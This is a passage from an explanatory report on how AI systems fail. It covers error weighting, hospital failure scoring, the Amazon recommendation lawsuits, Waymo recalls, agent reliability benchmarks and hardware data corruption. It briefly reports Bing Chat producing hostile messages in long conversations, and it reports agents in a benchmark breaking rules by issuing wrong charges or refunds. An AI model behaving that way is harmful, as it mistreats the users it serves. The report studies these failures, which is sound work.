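| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 1 in 3 |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9995 percent of passengers and find no suspects.

The length of the watchlist matters as well, because the system compares each passenger with every face on it. If each comparison has a one in a million chance of a false match and the list has 10,000 faces, about 1 percent of innocent passengers will match somebody, assuming that the comparisons are independent. That is roughly 20,000 people a week. A developer could truthfully advertise an error rate of one in a million per comparison, even though the airport's error rate per passenger would be about 10,000 times higher.

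To decide whether such a system is worth having, an operator has to give the two kinds of error different weights:

expected harm = misses × harm per miss + false matches × harm per false match.

Suppose that stopping an innocent passenger does $100 worth of harm in delay and distress, and that each suspect who gets through does $10 million worth. Without the system, ten suspects get through and the harm is $100 million. With it, the harm is $15 million a week, made up of $5 million from misses and $10 million from 100,000 false matches. But if the airport used the same system, with the same error rates, to look for ten known shoplifters who each do $1,000 worth of harm, it would do $10 million worth of harm to innocent passengers each week to prevent less than $10,000 in thefts.

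Adding everything up in dollars doesn't show who is harmed. The people who suffer from false matches are not the people who cause the danger, and they may be the same people every time, since a man who resembles a suspect will probably set off the alarm whenever he flies. Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows for more than one kind of damage, so an analyst can report the harm to innocent passengers separately from the harm that suspects do.

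Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm depends on what the system is used for. In cancer screening, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, whereas a spam filter often does more harm by hiding a genuine message than by letting an advertisement through. Developers can account for this when they set the score at which the system raises an alarm.

### Scoring failures in a hospital

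Hospitals seldom have good estimates of how often each thing goes wrong or what it costs. Many use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) instead. A team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and gives each failure three ranks from 1 to 10. Multiplying the ranks gives the *risk priority number*:

*RPN* = *O* × *S* × *D*.

*O* (occurrence) is how often the failure happens, *S* (severity) is how bad its effects are, and *D* (lack of detectability) is how likely the failure is to escape notice.

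Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply this method to a simplified procedure in which an AI system marks possible tumours in a scan, and one or more physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The three work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital, and they took the method from radiotherapy, where clinics have long used complicated and not entirely reliable machines on patients. These are some of their scores:

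| Failure and its cause | *O* | *S* | *D* | *RPN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI output because of a hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong AI output because of unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong AI output because the model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Physician misreads the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physician misreads the data because the AI output is wrong | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

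Mercolli and colleagues consider hardware failures rare and almost certain to be noticed, although one could seriously delay a patient's treatment. A model that is not robust can go wrong when its input varies slightly. It might fail to mark a tumour, and the physicians might then choose the wrong treatment without ever discovering the error. The score of 240 is deliberately pessimistic because, in the first round, the team ignores any existing hospital checks and assumes the worst about a model whose robustness is unknown. Mercolli and colleagues want developers to give hospitals the results of their robustness tests so that teams don't have to make such assumptions.

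The hospital then adds safeguards, such as a second physician who must approve each decision, and scores the process again. If the safeguards reduced *D* for the non-robust model from 10 to 3, the score would fall from 240 to 72.

The method's weakness is that it multiplies ranks as if they were quantities. A score of 240 is 48 times a score of 5, but the risk isn't necessarily 48 times as large. An occurrence rank of 1 means the failure happens in less than 0.01 percent of cases, and a rank of 10 means it happens in more than 5 percent, so the frequency grows at least 500-fold while the rank grows tenfold. If each step up in rank multiplies the frequency by the same factor, that factor is roughly two.

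This casts doubt on the tie at 120. Physicians misreading the data because of wrong AI output has an occurrence rank of 6, and misreading it through their own error has a rank of 3. With each step doubling the frequency, the AI-related failure is about eight times as frequent, not twice. The two failures would be equally risky only if colleagues were eight times as likely to overlook the human error, and the ranks of 4 and 2 do not show that they are.

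Multiplying ranks can even put failures in the wrong order. A failure with a severity of 1, which means "no effect", scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 if it happens all the time and always escapes notice. A catastrophic failure with an occurrence of 2 and a *D* of 4 scores 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, so a team that worked in order of score would deal with the harmless failure first.

This criticism does not change the comparison between hardware and the non-robust model, because the model has the higher rank in all three columns and any reasonable way of combining the ranks would put it first. A wrong rank could affect the comparison more. Some hardware faults change a result without raising any alarm, and for these *D* should be close to 10, which would raise the hardware score from 5 to about 50.

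A hospital with records can replace the ranks with estimates of the real quantities. It can then calculate a failure's expected harm by multiplying its frequency by the chance that nobody catches it and by the harm it does when missed. If a hospital has no records, ranking is still a useful way to get a team of physicians, physicists and technicians to discuss each step. The team can guard against the worst distortions by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

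### Can uses be sorted into low and high stakes?

Designers often sort uses by their stakes before calculating anything. Google's guide classes play, light entertainment, experimentation and "non-essential recommendations" as lower-stakes, and decisions about health, safety or money, along with sensitive social situations, as higher-stakes. The European Union's AI Act similarly sorts systems into legal classes, with spam filters in the lowest.

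This works well for typical errors. Hardly anyone suffers from a bad film recommendation, and it would be wasteful to test a playlist generator as thoroughly as a radiotherapy machine. But the same product can have both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. A translation app that spoils a dinner by mistranslating a menu could also mistranslate a patient's allergies in an emergency room. Google's guide describes a travel app that suggests fun holiday activities to someone who has booked a trip to a family funeral. It also advises designers to consider the user's circumstances, because people who are new to a task or in a hurry are less likely to catch an error.

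A product's official category can also be a poor guide to risk. Zanotti and colleagues cite the criticism that the AI Act treats software classed as a medical device as high-risk however people use it, while a smartwatch may pose similar risks but fall outside the rules because it is classed as a lifestyle product.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest cases to account for when sorting AI uses by how much harm their errors cause. Most messages that a spam filter hides are worthless, but one might contain the date of an operation. Product recommendations are central to a series of lawsuits over people's deaths, although they seem even safer than spam filtering.

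### The lawsuits over Amazon's recommendations

Since 2022, families in the United States have been suing Amazon over the suicides of relatives who swallowed a toxic chemical they had bought on its website. On February 19, 2026, the Washington State Supreme Court ruled on two of these suits, which concern four people aged 17 to 27. According to the court's opinion in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2026), the families allege that features such as "Frequently bought together" showed people who looked at the chemical other products that would help them use it for suicide, and that Amazon sent reminder emails advertising these products. They also say that parents had been warning Amazon about such deaths since 2018, and that it deleted customer reviews in which relatives described the deaths. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

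Amazon argued that it had no duty to prevent the misuse of a product that was not defective and was obviously dangerous. It said such a duty could make retailers liable for selling any product after hearing of a single misuse. An appeals court ruled for Amazon in 2024 because the deaths were suicides, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that suicide does not automatically rule out a claim against the seller, that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care, and that a jury must decide whether the deaths were foreseeable. Amazon can still raise its defences later.

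In a separate opinion in the same case, Justice González focused on the recommendations. "Algorithms are not neutral," he wrote, and he saw no difference between marketing the products together online and putting them side by side on a shelf. In his view, if the families prove their allegations, a jury could find that Amazon acted recklessly or intentionally, which is worse than negligence. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the case, argues in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* that Amazon collects so much data about its customers that it has a better idea than other sellers of how they will use a product.

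If the allegations are true, the recommender may have done what its designers built it to do. Software that learns which products customers view or buy together will link these products if enough people buy them together, whatever the reason. By the usual measures of quality, such as how often customers click or buy, these suggestions would count as successes. They would not be among the 900,000 unwanted suggestions in the earlier comparison, so reducing the error rate would not have helped. The fault would lie in the specification, which rewarded sales and made no exception for dangerous combinations.

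Very few such cases are enough to change the expected harm. In the earlier comparison, each suggestion did an average of $0.0009 worth of harm. If one suggestion in a billion contributes to a death, and we value that death at $1,000,000, as we did the missed cancer, this adds $0.001 per suggestion and more than doubles the total. A developer who tested the recommender on a million suggestions would almost certainly see no such case. Recommenders as a class can still count as low-stakes, but only if somebody checks separately for the few products where a suggestion could lead to a death.

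Amazon has changed its rules since the deaths. According to The Spokesman-Review's *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*, it restricted high concentrations of the chemical to business customers in 2022. It banned them altogether in November 2025, as CBS News' *Lawsuit against Amazon over suicides linked to chemical can go to trial* reports. Amazon says that it disagrees with the ruling, that customer safety is a top priority, and that the product "can be misused" like many others. (In the United States, anyone in a suicidal crisis can call or text 988 at any time.)

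The ruling returned the two suits to King County Superior Court, where they can go to trial, but it doesn't make Amazon liable. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived another suit, over the deaths of two teenagers, which a lower court had dismissed in 2023. The court concluded in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) that under Washington law a seller can be liable for negligence even if its product isn't defective, but the judges expressed no view on whether the families will win. The families' lawyers wrote in C.A. Goldberg's *9th Circuit rules that Amazon owes a duty* (2026) that they had brought ten suits for 29 families, and that all ten were moving to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. News outlets had reported no trial, verdict or settlement by early December 2026.

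Courts elsewhere may decide differently. *No liability for selling preservative, aka ‘suicide powder’* (Fisher, December 2026) reported that Alabama's Supreme Court had barred suits against another company that once sold the same chemical.

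## How do difficult conditions make AI systems fail?

A system's error rate depends on the conditions in which people use it. A model that rarely misses a pedestrian on a dry afternoon may miss many in fog, and a developer who tested it only on dry afternoons won't know this. Difficult conditions can remove information, as when fog hides a pedestrian. They can also create situations the training examples didn't cover, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. More training can help with unfamiliar situations, but it can't restore information that never reached the sensors.

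### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and the situations in which it is used. Suppose a model detects 99 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 70 percent in fog. If 2 percent of the pedestrians in the developer's test appear in fog, the model detects 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 70 = 98.4 percent of all pedestrians in the test. In a coastal town where half of the pedestrians appear in fog, the same model detects 84.5 percent.

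In this example only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. In a *label shift*, the mix of correct answers changes. The clinic in the earlier example had 440 patients with disease A and 560 with disease B, and the best rule was to diagnose B when there was a rash and A when there was none. If an outbreak makes B five times as common and the symptoms of each disease stay the same, the clinic has 3,240 patients, and the old rule is wrong for 920 of them, or 28 percent. Diagnosing B for everyone would be wrong for only 14 percent.

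In a *concept shift*, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, a green light normally means go, but it can mean stop when an officer is directing traffic. A model can learn this exception from examples if the officer is visible in the image. But if a lorry hides the officer, the image looks the same as on any other day, even though the car should now stop.

Unfamiliar inputs are especially dangerous because the model's scores may not show that anything is wrong. A typical image classifier ends by dividing 100 percent among a fixed list of categories. If the list consists of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the image shows a sofa in the road, the classifier still divides 100 percent among those three, and one of them may get 95. Training corrected the model's scores for cars, cyclists and pedestrians but never for sofas. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but they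 have to train that on examples too, and the next strange object may not resemble any of them.

### What weather and dirt do to sensors

Fog consists of water droplets roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across. They scatter some of the light from an object away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it, which covers the image with a bright veil. The contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance:

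*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*βd*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air, *d* is the distance and *β* measures how dense the fog is. If visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22 percent of its contrast.

Many self-driving cars also have *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Each pulse crosses the fog twice, which reduces the echo to e^(−2*βd*) of its clear-air strength. In the same fog, that is about 5 percent for an object 50 metres away and about 0.25 percent for one at 100 metres. The droplets also produce echoes, which can look like an obstacle just in front of the car. Software can filter out the fog by discarding weak, scattered echoes, but a pedestrian in dark clothing also returns a weak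 echo. As with the stop signs, a threshold that prevents more false alarms also causes more misses.

Ordinary rain dims the view less than dense fog does because raindrops, though much larger than fog droplets, are also much sparser. Rain causes more trouble once it lands. A drop on the camera lens bends light and distorts part of the image. A wet road acts like a mirror, filling the image with reflected headlights and sending much of the lidar's beam away from the car, so the road surface and its markings return little light. Spray from lorries can hide the vehicle ahead even after the rain has stopped.

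Snow hides information that a self-driving car needs and changes how the road looks. Falling snow returns lidar echoes, and snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs. Ploughed snow can narrow a road by a metre or more, making a map from October inaccurate by January. A model trained in a warm city may therefore have to handle missing information and unfamiliar scenes on the same street.

Glare destroys information inside the camera because each pixel can record brightness only up to a maximum. Anything brighter gets the same value. If the maximum is 255, the camera may record both a white lorry and the bright sky behind it as 255, and lose the edge between them. The camera can shorten its exposure, but then the shaded parts of the road may turn black. Later processing can't recover an edge that the camera didn't record. Glare affects lidar less because lidar supplies its own light,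 although sunlight adds noise and shortens its range. The nine Tesla crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions involved a system that relied on cameras alone.

Dirt on a camera lens is too close to be in focus, so a small speck usually appears as a soft, dim patch, which is harder to distinguish from a shadow. Dirt on a lidar's window weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back, so a film that lets half the light through reduces the echo to a quarter of its strength. Because the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of its distance, this film halves the range at which the lidar can detect such a surface.

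Automotive radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss. Its picture is much coarser than that of a camera or lidar, so a car left with only radar may detect something ahead without being able to identify it.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Good sensors don't prevent all failures in difficult conditions. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and the cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. When the company finds a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo can change the cars' software remotely, so a recall usually means an update or a restriction on where they may drive. In several of these reports, Waymo says the car had detected the hazard.

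On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but in deep water it only delays the loss of control. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from stretches of faster road that were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

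Roadworks are difficult for self-driving cars because temporary signs and cones override the painted lanes and the car's map. In April 2026, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS San Francisco that his taxi sped up among construction signs and lights. Police chased the car, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

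Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. It began returning to freeways on June 25. But its taxis had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The article also reports that a taxi tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way.

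California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, 2026, it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where somebody directs traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents and that it was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

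The June update clearly did not prepare the cars for every closure. Waymo attributes the later incidents to "unusual circumstances", so they may have had different causes from those in the spring. A road crew can close a lane with cones, flares, a lorry with a flashing arrow, a police car or many combinations of these, so software that handles every closure in a test can still fail at one that is marked differently.

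### An officer out of sight and a city without traffic lights

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Reuters reports that the taxi followed the officer's directions, but that something then blocked its view of the officer. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car website AutoSpies, the taxi stopped as directed on May 8, 2026, and passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

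A model that used only the latest images would have had no evidence of the order to stop. That evidence was available a moment earlier, so software can deal with the problem by storing the order and setting how long it lasts. If that time is too short, the car drives into crossing traffic, and if it is too long, the car blocks the junction after the officer has left. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

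Other conditions are manageable for one car but not for hundreds at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request for confirmation. The company later said its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests came faster than employees could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later announced an update to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

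In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, nine employees can just keep up. If a blackout raises the rate to 12 requests an hour per car, the company needs at least 100 employees. A test in which one car meets one dark traffic light would not reveal the staff shortage, even if the car handled the junction perfectly.

### Stopped school buses

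All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off, passing the extended arms on both sides. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

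Waymo traced the problem to a conflict between two rules. Its software is supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, because children may be crossing, but also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

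Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour. It updated the software between November 5 and 17, recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, and said that no collisions had occurred. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations by then, including one while a student was still crossing the road.

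The incidents continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, but it drove on after a remote employee wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, the Waymo taxi and five ordinary passenger vehicles.

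On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced an investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

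Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, but the new investigation came almost a year after it. More incidents could therefore fall into the later period even if the cars had become safer at each bus. Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an incident leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. A better measure would be the proportion of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally before and after the update. These incidents also do not show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers, who the company says have serious crashes far more often.

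### Difficult conditions for software agents

Conditions also change for software agents, such as one that books flights. A database may stop responding, a programmer may rename a field, or a customer may type a request in fragments. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affected 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

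The Princeton University researchers used two sets of tasks. The first has 165 questions from a test called GAIA that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run programs. The second has 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The researchers left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

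They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they derived from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its actual success? |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much harm could that do? |

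Each task was run five times to measure consistency. Where the model allowed it, the software was set to pick the highest-scoring fragment of text at every step, without deliberate randomness. Results can still vary because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two fragments have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the run may then differ too.

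The formula for outcome consistency is

*C*_out = average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²,

where *p̂* is the proportion of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Suppose one agent always succeeds at six of ten tasks and always fails at the other four, while another succeeds at every task in three runs out of five. Both are right 60 percent of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.04. The first agent's owner can find the four difficult tasks and give them to someone else.

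With so few runs, *C*_out is a rough measure. An agent with a 50% chance of success in every run would score 0.2 on average, because luck alone often produces the same result in four or five runs. An agent that fails every run also gets a perfect score, so *C*_out is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. For tool faults the formula is

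*R*_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is the agent's normal accuracy and Acc_fault is its accuracy with the faults. An agent that drops from 70 to 63 percent scores 0.9. The researchers made each call to a tool fail with a probability of 0.2. The most common faults were timeouts, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, and lost connections. A few calls returned incomplete, garbled or empty data.

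Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA despite these faults. But the test was milder than a fault probability of 0.2 implies. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also makes up to three attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2 percent of calls end in a fault the agent must handle. If a task needs 20 calls, about 65 percent of runs would contain no such fault. The high scores therefore show that agents handle occasional faults, but not how they would perform during a long outage.

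Changing the data format also hardly reduced most models' accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM, without changing the meaning. They caution that deployed agents face a much wider range of changes.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. They suggest that the airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a few possible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, where GAIA tasks often lead, a slight misreading can start a different search, and every later step may build on it.

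Some of the effect may come from rewordings that changed the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paper's example of a reworded version asks directly for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country and its capital. If other versions dropped or blurred a detail, agents could fail for reasons other than sensitivity to wording.

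To test predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded after every task. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than earlier models at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds at 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show its owner which results to check.

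The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. The paper credits this product to Kaplan and Garrick, although they objected to defining risk that way. Rabanser and colleagues share Kaplan and Garrick's concern about averages, so they leave safety out of the overall reliability score.

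That overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the formulas, since an old model that failed nearly everything would get a high consistency score and a better model could easily score lower. The paper gives the same explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder tasks. This explanation can't account for the rewording results, because that score is a ratio of accuracies.

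Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do. For each set, they used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold could give quite different results. A language model judged the rule violations and could have misjudged some. Removing deliberate randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The choice of measures was also partly subjective.

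Long conversations are another difficult condition, and these tests hardly cover them. The paper recounts that Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and produced hostile messages in long exchanges soon after its launch in 2023. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Like Waymo when it took its cars off the freeways, Microsoft kept its system out of conditions the system could not handle.

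### Will more capable models be reliable enough?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of success every time. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

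For consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because accuracy guarantees a minimum consistency score well before it reaches 100 percent. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60 percent accuracy, 0.36 at 80 percent, 0.81 at 95 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. Developers who raise accuracy on a set of tasks from 80 to 99 percent will therefore also make the agent consistent on those tasks, even if they don't aim to.

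Good performance under ordinary conditions does not guarantee robustness. An agent could succeed at 99 percent of tasks when the instructions are clear but only half when a hurried customer types the request, and tests with clear instructions would not reveal the problem. More capable models may well handle unfamiliar conditions better, as people with broad experience often do. But developers can find out how much better only by testing under those conditions, and some, such as a citywide blackout, are hard to foresee.

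## How does faulty hardware produce wrong results?

A model can fail even in good conditions if a chip miscalculates. Large AI models run on *graphics processing units* (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Nearly all the results are correct. But developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and at that scale even very rare hardware faults occur regularly.

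### Crashes and silent errors

Some hardware faults are obvious. A GPU stops responding, or its circuits detect an error they cannot repair and halt the program. The operators lose time, but they can replace the machine and restart from the latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a training job of that size fails every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs stop for the ten minutes a restart takes, only 44 percent of the time goes into training. The engineers raised this to 80 percent by dividing the GPUs into groups that can restart separately.

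In *silent data corruption*, hardware produces a wrong result without raising an alert or leaving a record. The program then uses the result as if it were correct. In one case Meta mentions, a single miscalculation led to missing rows in a data-processing program.

Hardware faults also differ in how long they last. A *transient* fault does no permanent damage. A particle of radiation can leave enough electric charge in a circuit to cause a *bit flip*, an accidental change of a binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A brief dip in voltage can delay a signal, so the circuit reads the previous value. Repeating the calculation will probably give the right result. A *permanent* fault, such as a wire stuck at 1, stays in the chip. Some lasting defects cause only *intermittent* errors. For example, a worn transistor might switch slightly too late, which causes errors only when the chip is hot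 or when certain numbers send a signal through it. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace permanent and intermittent faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in use, and ageing.

Radiation is the best-known cause of bit flips, but it is probably a minor one in data centres. According to Meta, engineers had reduced radiation-induced bit flips to about one fault per million devices, while silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. These figures have no time period, so they allow only a rough comparison.

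### What one flipped bit can do

The effect of a flip depends heavily on which digit it hits. Many AI models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Apart from a few special codes, the value of a number is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128),

where *s* is the sign bit and *E* and *F* are the exponent and fraction bits, read as whole numbers. For 0.5, *s* is 0, *E* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and *F* is 0. The table shows what a single flip does to it.

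| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The two highest exponent bits have opposite effects because one was 1 and the other was 0. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. Flipping exponent bit *j* (counting from 0 at the low end) multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. For the highest bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes most of the numbers in a typical model, so flipping it usually makes the number enormous.

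Small errors often disappear. Suppose a chip adds 0.504 instead of 0.5 to a total of about 100. Near 100, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so rounding almost always removes the difference of 0.004. Many models also replace negative numbers with zero at certain points, so an error in a negative number has no effect as long as the number stays negative. Even an error that reaches the output may not matter, since a car's software will brake for a stop sign whether the sign's score is 0.93 or 0.92.

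An error of 10³⁸ makes every other number in a sum negligible. Doubling about 1.7 × 10³⁸ exceeds the largest number the format can hold, so the result becomes infinity. If the program then subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is a special code, NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so one NaN can spread through an entire calculation.

### A corrupted value in training

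During training, the program calculates a *gradient*, a list that gives the direction and strength of the correction for each of the model's adjustable numbers. In a large job, many GPUs hold copies of the model and work on different examples. They then average their gradients so every copy receives the same update. Suppose that, for one adjustable number, 999 GPUs calculate a gradient value of 0.01 and one defective GPU calculates 1.7 × 10³⁸. The average is 1.7 × 10³⁵, and all 1,000 copies use it.

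Most training programs limit the damage by *gradient clipping*, which shrinks the whole gradient if it is too large. Clipping makes the corrupted entry manageable but reduces the correct entries to almost nothing. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the size of the gradient is infinite and clipping multiplies every entry by zero. In a large job, this would discard every GPU's work for that step, and the model would continue in the direction of its earlier updates. Without clipping, training can stall completely, because common training methods divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and once that average is infinite, every later update is zero.

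The first visible sign is often a spike in the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Software bugs and unstable training settings also cause loss spikes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which engineers ran the same training job ten times from one checkpoint. The loss spiked in six runs but at different steps, whereas a bug would usually cause trouble at the same point each time. The engineers stopped the job and took the suspect machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

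A silent error can also cause a crash later, in a different part of the program. In another ByteDance case, a GPU made a mistake while preparing to sort pieces of text into groups, and the program stopped a few lines later because two tables had different sizes. The error message pointed to correct code, which is why engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software bug that does not exist.

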